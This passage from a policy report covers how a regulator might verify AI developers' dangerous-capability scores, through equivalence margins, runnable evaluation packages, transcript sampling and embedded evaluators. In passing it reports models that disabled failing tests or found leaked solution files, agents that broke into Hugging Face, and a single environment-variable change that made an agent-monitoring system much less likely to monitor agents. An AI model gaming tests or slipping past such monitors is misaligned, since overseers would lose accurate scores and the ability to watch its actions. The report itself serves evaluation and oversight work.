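Here σ_R² is the reproducibility variance, σ_L² is the variance between laboratories and σ_r² is the repeatability variance. *Statistical evaluation of measurement precision in linear dose-response relationships via interlaboratory studies* (2026) points out that some engineers use "reproducibility" for σ_L² alone. A regulator should therefore check which definition a report uses.

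Takeshita and Suzuki give an example with pass-or-fail results. Ten laboratories each tested for *Listeria* bacteria five times. Eight detected the bacteria every time, and two detected them in three of the five tests. The estimated repeatability variance was 0.060. The estimated variance between laboratories was 0.016, a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. More tests at a single laboratory would not have revealed the variation between laboratories.

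To compare two evaluation teams, the regulator can add the between-team variance once for each team:

SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + 2σ_L²)

If the standard deviation between teams were 5 points, the standard error for the invented comparison would rise from about 7 points to 10, and the prediction interval would widen to about 43% to 81%. The regulator's 51% would then fall inside the interval, but so would a score of 44%, which is well below the threshold. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) supports including both kinds of variation when predicting a new study's result.

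Running more attempts cannot make up for a large variance between teams. Even if both teams run every task thousands of times, they can show equivalence within 5 points only if the standard deviation between teams is below about 2 points. Teams that want a narrow margin first need to make their set-ups more alike, most obviously by sharing code.

Nobody knows how much scores on dangerous-capability tests usually vary between teams. The six pairs of scores from Singapore and Korea suggest a standard deviation of about 7 points, or only 2 if the one pair with a large disagreement is excluded, and both figures include variation due to chance. Other fields have better estimates. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) cites typical variation of under 10% of the average result for enzyme tests and 20 to 50% for tests in cells or living animals. The equivalent figure for scores of 62%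 and 51% is about 14%, but AI evaluators have no norm to compare it with.

ISO 5725 also assumes that every laboratory follows the same method. Two teams that rebuild a test from a vague description may follow different methods, so their results will probably vary more than those of laboratories that share a protocol.

Even the error bars for a single run may be too narrow. Miller found that standard errors on one reading test were about three times larger after allowing for questions that shared a passage. If the 100 cyber tasks came from 20 target systems with five tasks each, and the model solved either all five tasks on a system or none, the test would provide only as much information as 20 independent tasks, and the developer's standard error would be 11 points instead of 5. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found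 that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

### The Code's "negligible margin of error"

The European Commission's Code of Practice uses a related idea to compare two models. A developer can avoid some duties if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. One condition, in Appendix 2.2, is that the new model's scores on relevant benchmarks are lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The Code does not give a numerical threshold for "negligible".

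A developer could read the phrase as allowing any difference that is not statistically significant. Suppose the reference model solved 62 of 100 cyber tasks and the new one solved 71. The difference has a z of about 1.4, so the developer could call it a chance result and claim the exemption. With the same percentages on 1,000 tasks, z would be above 4. This reading would give developers an incentive to use small tests.

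Other wording in the same appendix counts against this interpretation. Developers must account for uncertainty, including measurement error, with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". More uncertainty should therefore make the exemption harder to get. A one-sided equivalence test would have that effect:

(s_new − s_reference) + 1.645 × SE(difference) < Δ

In the example, the left side is about 20 points, so the new model would qualify only if the AI Office accepted a margin above 20. The Code also lets developers disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk. This suggests that Δ can be greater than zero, but the AI Office would still have to choose its value.

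Appendix 2.2 does not cover reruns of the same model. The Code separately requires reproducibility and calls for "consistent results", but it does not say how far results can differ and still be consistent. A developer and a regulator could therefore both follow the Code and disagree about whether a rerun score of 51% matches an original score of 62%.

### Finding the cause of a mismatch

When two scores differ, the regulator first has to find out whether there is anything to explain. Alongi and colleagues distinguish an imprecise study, which calls for another study, from a real difference between studies, which may be a finding in its own right. The following order should avoid some wasted effort:

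1. Run the regulator's own set-up twice and compare the scores.
2. Grade both teams' transcripts with the same grader.
3. List the tasks on which the teams got different results, and read those transcripts.
4. Replace one part of the regulator's set-up at a time with the developer's.
5. Run the whole test again with the corrected set-up, and report both the old and new scores.

The first step is a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, as in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. If its own runs differ from each other by 11 points, the regulator should make more attempts before looking for a cause.

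Regrading, as explained earlier, then shows how much of the difference came from the grader.

In the paired example, the regulator would read the transcripts for the 18 tasks that only the developer's run solved and the seven that only its own run solved, looking for crashes, refusals, missing tools and attempts that ran out of tokens. If eight of those 18 failures ended at the token limit, the regulator would change that limit first.

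Several attempts per task make this much easier. The Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* points out that an agent can get the same average score whether it fails on the same tasks every time or on different ones in each run. If the developer's agent solved a task in all ten attempts and the regulator's agent never solved it, the difference probably has a specific cause, whereas a drop from six successes to four probably does not.

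Changing a setting and rerunning only the 18 lost tasks can make a useless change look effective. If the model had a 50% chance of solving each task, it would solve about nine of them on a second attempt with nothing changed. The regulator should therefore also rerun the same tasks with its old set-up and compare the two results.

Changing one factor at a time shows what each factor does alone but can miss the effects of combinations. For example, a larger token budget may help only if the scaffold can also summarise old turns. If the regulator has the developer's whole set-up, it can swap half the parts at once and see whether the difference disappears. By repeating this on the half responsible, it should find a single cause among ten parts in about four rounds. If the regulator has only the documents, it can test its own guesses but cannot confirm which one the developer used.

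The regulator should treat low and high reruns differently. A low score may come from the elicitation gap, so the regulator should keep treating the developer's 62% as the better estimate of the danger until it finds the cause. If it finds that the developer's grader accepted wrong answers, it can lower the estimate.

If the rerun had scored 73%, the regulator would first have to rule out leaked answers, unintended shortcuts and lenient grading. If it ruled these out, the 73% should replace the developer's 62%, even if the developer followed its own procedure perfectly.

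An equivalence test can reflect this asymmetry because its two limits don't have to be the same distance from zero, as Lakens notes. A regulator might accept a rerun up to 8 points below the original but investigate one more than 3 points above it. For tests of behaviour, where the asymmetry is weaker, symmetrical limits may make more sense.

### Who should set the margin, and when

The margin should come from the smallest difference that would change a decision. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of a 100-millimetre pain scale for lower back pain. The smallest difference that matters on it is 9 millimetres, because that is where patients start to say they feel "slightly better". For a dangerous-capability test, the equivalent would be a difference that could change the safeguards a model needs.

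The distance between the original score and the threshold is a useful guide to how wide the margin should be. The developer's 62% is 12 points above the threshold of 50%, so a true difference of 5 points would not affect the conclusion. If the developer had reported 52%, the same difference could reverse it. One possible rule caps the margin at half the distance to the threshold. For the biology task on which Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 against a threshold of 0.80, the margin would be at most 0.005, which is too narrow for any realistic rerun. The regulator would do better to treat a score that close as having crossed the threshold.

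Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis for a margin can use the smallest one they have the resources to test. For two independent runs of 100 tasks, that would be about 20 points. A regulator shouldn't accept this, because a model that scored 62% could then count as matching one that scored well below the threshold.

Developers know the most about how much their scores vary, but they have an incentive to ask for a wide margin if they want their results confirmed. A regulator also has incentives, and could set a wide margin to avoid disputes or one so narrow that every developer fails. An international body such as the network of government institutes could measure how much results usually vary between teams, but it would not know how much a given difference matters for each developer's threshold.

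The regulator is probably the best body to decide how far a rerun can differ from the original and still count as a match, because it has to act on the result and answer for the decision. It should ask the developer for data on repeated runs and publish its reasons for the margin it sets, as far as secrecy allows.

When the criterion is chosen may matter more than who chooses it. Once everyone has seen the results of 62% and 51%, the developer can argue for the prediction interval and the regulator for equivalence within 5 points. Both arguments are reasonable, and each side would know which one favoured it. Spence and Stanley see an advantage in prediction intervals because researchers can calculate them before a replication begins. They can also set an equivalence margin that early.

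The margin must be set before the rerun produces a score, and preferably before the original evaluation, so that the developer can plan enough attempts to make the margin achievable. Signatories of the Code already have to define risk tiers in their safety frameworks, where they could also propose a margin for each threshold for the AI Office to accept or change.

The regulator should also decide in advance what to do after an indeterminate result, which is very likely with 100 tasks. The sensible default is to make more attempts on the same tasks and keep the safeguards required at the higher score until those attempts have been scored.

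## What a regulator needs besides the documents

A regulator that wants to make more attempts at the developer's tasks needs the tasks themselves and software that runs them the way the developer did, and written records include neither. The developer can supply some of what is missing by handing over files, but the rest requires outside staff to watch the work or do it themselves.

### A package that can be run

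A runnable package contains every part of an evaluation except the model: the scaffold's code, the container images, the prompts, the test items, the grader and complete logs. With such a package for the invented cyber evaluation, a regulator could run the developer's own test on the right model snapshot, without having to guess which of 1,024 possible tests the developer ran.

Existing software already saves part of this. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software, writes a log for every run:

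| Part of the log | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Evaluation details | The task and its options, the model's name, the date, the version of Inspect and an identifier for the version of the code |
| Plan | The steps the scaffold followed and the sampling settings |
| Samples | Each attempt's input, correct answer, messages, output and score |
| Events | Every call to the model or a tool, in order |
| Results and statistics | The overall scores and the number of tokens used |

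A regulator can regrade a finished log. Inspect can also save the exact requests it sends to a model's provider, which would reveal a setting that never reached the provider, as in Agno's temperature bug. But the developer still has to store the code and container images alongside the log.

NIST's draft guidance, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark tests of language models and agents, from choosing a benchmark to reporting the results. NIST took comments until 31 March 2026 and does not seem to have published a final version. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on the draft and adds some practices that would help a regulator. It recommends that testers number each version of an evaluation, so that readers can tell a redesign from a bug fix. It also recommends that they record whether safeguards were on and how they tried to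 bypass them, and label each log as a debugging run, a development run or a final test.

Without those labels, a regulator who received 40 logs of the cyber evaluation from the developer could not tell whether 62% came from a planned final run or from the best of 40 runs. Both documents are voluntary, however, so a developer can ignore them.

A regulator with the package still lacks the model, and the package may depend on a grader that its provider has retired. The Frontier Model Forum points out that some techniques also rely on infrastructure that a company cannot securely share. Before filing the package, a developer can find hidden dependencies by asking an employee who did not work on the evaluation to install the package on a clean machine and run a few tasks.

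### Full transcripts

Transcripts are the easiest evidence to use, because reading them requires neither the model nor its hardware. They can show that a score is too high or too low. The International Network's guide tells testers to look for models that searched for the answers online, disabled failing tests or found solution files left in the environment, all of which inflate a score. It also mentions misread instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals, which lower it.

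How much a regulator finds depends on how many transcripts it gets beyond the Code's minimum of five random samples. If the developer made one attempt at each of the 100 cyber tasks, the chance that a sample contains at least one faulty attempt is:

| Attempts with the fault | Five transcripts | 25 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 97% | Almost 100% |
| 20 of 100 | 68% | Almost 100% |
| 5 of 100 | 23% | 77% |
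| 1 of 100 | 5% | 25% |

Five transcripts are enough to reveal a fault that affects every attempt, such as a missing hacking tool or a time limit that is far too short, but they are nearly useless for finding rare faults. If the model cheated in five of the 100 attempts, its score without cheating would be 57% instead of 62%, and the sample would probably include none of those five. A sample of five would miss even a fault in 44 of the 100 attempts about one time in twenty.

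The developer also draws the sample, so the regulator has to trust that the draw was random. The regulator could instead require the developer to list a hash of every transcript, and then draw the sample itself. If the developer replaced an unfavorable transcript after the draw, the new hash would not match the list.

An investigation at OpenAI shows why completeness matters. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days there studying how OpenAI's agents had behaved when they broke into Hugging Face. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that the investigators had to ask how OpenAI had assembled its datasets, and that they requested a fuller set of transcripts because the first had limitations. There was so much material that they delegated a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which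 were often unreliable.

A regulator would face the same problem on a smaller scale. Five attempts at each of 100 tasks, with a budget of 50 million tokens per attempt, could use up to 25 billion tokens. Much of that would be repeated, but people could still read only a fraction of the rest. The International Network suggests using keyword searches and AI scanners, and having people check the scanners' results on a representative sample.

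### A rerun with the regulator in the room

When a developer cannot send its infrastructure to the regulator, the regulator's staff can work on site. They could watch the developer's engineers run the evaluation, or run it themselves on the developer's systems.

Watching the developer's engineers run the test is faster than having the regulator's staff run it, since the engineers already know the software. It also reveals habits that nobody wrote down. If an engineer restarts a crashed container by hand or deletes a corrupted attempt, the regulator can note it and ask whether the same thing happened in the original run. When the regulator's staff run the test themselves, it takes longer but shows whether the instructions are complete, because no engineer is silently correcting them.

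In either case, the regulator should choose the tasks on the day and keep its own copy of the logs. A visit might allow time for only 30 of the 100 tasks. With one attempt at each, a score near 62% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so a short visit is a much better check of the procedure than of the score.

Inspectors in other fields already examine confidential material without taking it away. Charnock and colleagues describe European Central Bank inspections, in which the bank must provide a lockable office and inspectors get read-only access to the relevant systems. In US patent cases, reviewers read source code on the owner's secured computers, and the owner logs every inspection and lets no one take copies away.

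Illinois's SB 315 may create a regular occasion for such visits, because it requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance with the law. An auditor could witness part of an evaluation, although the audit requirement does not mention reruns.

A witness sees only what happens during the visit. If the developer has updated its scaffold since the original test, a score of 61% shows only that the current set-up produces about 61%, and the original might have produced something else. The developer can also rehearse. Unannounced visits, which Charnock and colleagues list as one option for on-site work, would make this harder, but the necessary chips may be busy when the team arrives.

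### A trial on a model with known scores

When a regulator's own set-up produces a low score, the regulator needs to know how much of the shortfall comes from its own elicitation. This report suggests that regulators could estimate this with the exercise proposed earlier for choosing evaluators, in which a team tests an older model without knowing the score that others reached. The closest existing advice comes from the International Network, which tells testers to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large discrepancies. That advice is meant to catch a model that a provider is serving in a degraded state, not to measure the testing team's skill.

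The testers should first evaluate a reference model with a known score, ideally the same developer's previous release, with the same time, budget and access they will have for the real rerun. Subtracting their score from the known score gives an estimate of their elicitation gap, which is how much of the model's known performance they failed to elicit. They then run the disputed evaluation on the new model using the same general approach.

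Suppose the testers reach 55% on the reference model, where others reached 70%, and 48% on the new model, where the developer reported 62%. They fall short by 15 and 14 points, so their weak elicitation could explain the whole gap on the new model, and the regulator has little reason to suspect the developer. If the testers had matched the known score on the reference model, the 14-point gap on the new model would need another explanation.

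These estimates are rough because each test had 100 tasks, with one attempt at each. The margin of error is about 13 points either way on the 15-point gap and about 19 points on the difference between the two shortfalls. Making several attempts per task or comparing the results with the reference results task by task would narrow both margins.

A gap measured on one model also may not carry over to the next, and more attempts would not solve that problem. Princeton's scaffold did better than Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.1 but much worse with Opus 4.5, so a trial on the older model would have made Princeton's team overconfident. The known score is only the best anyone has achieved so far, so the true gap may be larger. The regulator should therefore use the trial to decide whether its team is ready and how much weight to give the team's low scores, rather than add 15 points to every score.

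### Evaluators inside the company

All these additions begin after the developer has finished its evaluation, but an embedded evaluator could be present while it is still choosing prompts and discarding runs. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, defines embedded evaluation as giving qualified outsiders "employee-like access" to a developer's models, systems, staff and documentation over an extended period. The AI Office will hold an online workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. It has asked experts what access evaluators should have, when a developer may redact their reports, and whether a regulator should grade the evaluators.

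Besides the documents, a regulator rerunning an evaluation would benefit mainly from knowledge that was never written down. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that changing a single environment variable (a setting stored outside the main code) made the system misclassify agents' activity, so it was much less likely to monitor them. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A similar variable in evaluation software could change a score, and a regulator would probably not learn of it by reading the model report or watching the run.

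Embedded evaluators could also see the runs a developer leaves out, ask engineers to keep a snapshot before anyone deletes it, and record how much elicitation the team did. But most proposals for embedded evaluators are not aimed at repeating capability tests. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, prioritise three areas: how developers monitor their internal agents, how they restrict them, and whether their models are aligned. They recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter, and want the work to extend to other areas later.

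Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a model's final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Even a perfect rerun on the released snapshot would have missed it. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators take a developer's safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. This method would suit a disputed score well, because the evaluator could treat "the model solves 62 of 100 tasks, and we did our best to elicit its capabilities" as two claims and test each one.

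The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders, calls for independence, a range of expertise, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access equal to that of highly privileged employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September, but the first pilots offer less. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the interpretability company Goodfire and the non-profit laboratory Transluce.

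The pilot most relevant to reruns is described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will review some of the internal tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success). They will read many past transcripts and can run some of their own evaluations on the available models. Transluce states that this is not comparable to employee-like access. The terms of its pilot and Apollo's fall short of the Forum's conditions in several ways:

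| | What the AI Evaluator Forum asks for | What the pilots allow |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | The same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments | Transluce gets a handful of models and selected tests, and OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Staff | Candid one-to-one conversations with relevant employees | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone not approved in advance |
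| Publication | Findings and evidence, with time-limited redactions for a few specific reasons | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

The terms on staff come from NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). One researcher it interviewed, Sydney Von Arx, also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

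Some restrictions on what embedded evaluators can publish would matter a great deal for a rerun. Developers often measure dangerous abilities on versions they never release, and Transluce could not publish results about those versions. Its full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, not to a regulator. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer remembered an undocumented token limit, Apollo would have to meet one of those conditions before telling the public, though it can disclose that OpenAI declined to attest. A regulator that relies on embedded evaluators should therefore secure its own right to their unredacted findings.

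### Repeating the developer's mistakes

A sceptic could object that most of this effort tests only whether the developer was honest and careful about its procedure, and that the 62% could still be a poor measure of the model's ability. A regulator that runs the developer's package will repeat every mistake in it, such as an unsolvable task or a wrong file name in a prompt, and the scores will still agree.

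The objection is correct about what an exact rerun measures, but it does not make one pointless. The Frontier Model Forum separates "confirmation", which checks how a developer did its own assessment, from "robustness", which applies an outsider's methods to the same safety claim. They answer different questions, and a regulator with a runnable package can move from one to the other by replacing one part at a time:

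| | Developer's tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's set-up | Did the developer report its result accurately? | Does the result depend on these particular tasks? |
| Regulator's set-up | Did the developer's elicitation miss some of the model's ability? | Does an independent test also find the model dangerous? |

The exact rerun is a sensible first step. If the developer reports 62% and a regulator starts with new tasks and its own scaffold and gets 45%, it cannot tell whether the developer exaggerated, the tasks were harder or its own elicitation was worse. Once it has reproduced the 62% with the developer's package, it can change only the tasks and attribute any further difference to the new tasks or to chance.

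None of the four combinations shows whether the tasks resemble real hacking. The Forum recommends a separate methodology review, in which experts judge whether, for example, a set of hacking challenges tests offensive ability or only puzzle-solving. This review requires no computing, but it cannot catch errors that appear only when the test runs.

The Forum suggests that confirmation alone may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold, with robustness tests added for those near or above it. A weakness of this rule is that the distance to the threshold usually comes from the developer's own score, so a model that looks safe because of poor elicitation would get only confirmation, the check least able to expose the problem. A regulator should therefore spend a few days trying to beat even a low score with a different set-up.

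### Cost, security and hazardous information

An evaluation takes far more work once people have to be on site. METR's three-week assignment at Anthropic took about 15 working days of one person's time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, or roughly 500 working days. Developers also have to vet the visitors, provide devices and workspace, and assign staff to help them. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators to bear the heavier burden, because few organisations are qualified and each embedded team takes people away from other testing. Standard contracts and a dedicated contact at the company would save some of this time.

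A regulator could spend most of its money on the results that matter. It could ask for a package and full transcripts with every evaluation, since a developer can save them automatically at little extra cost. It could reserve witnessed reruns for scores that are surprising or close to a threshold, and run the trial on a known model once for each new team or major change of set-up.

A remote evaluator needs credentials that someone could steal and use over the internet. Evaluators who visit the developer's premises can instead work on company devices in a locked room, but they may overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to the evaluation. Charnock and colleagues suggest separating visitors from other operations and making evaluators wait before joining a competitor. US law already bars some senior bank examiners for one year from taking paid work at a bank they supervised.

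Developers may also want a say in who visits. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee in its pilot, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Nuclear safeguards offer a precedent, since states must consent to individual inspectors. A regulator could accept objections on security grounds, but it should require reasons, because otherwise a developer could turn away the most capable testers.

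Hazardous information limits all of these additions. UK AISI describes a tension between being open about methods and making concerning capabilities harder to replicate, and considers it an open question what evaluators should share. A complete package for a biology test might contain all the dangerous details that developers keep out of public reports. Charnock and colleagues warned in their earlier paper on access levels that a malicious evaluator could also use a helpful-only version of the model to prepare a real attack.

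Copies held by an evaluator or regulator can also leak or become evidence in court. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. For the most dangerous biology tests, the regulator could leave the items and transcripts in the developer's secured room, send suitably cleared experts to read them there, and take away only the verdicts, error counts and hashes. Most cyber transcripts need less caution, but one that shows an attack on an unpatched flaw in real software should stay in that room too.
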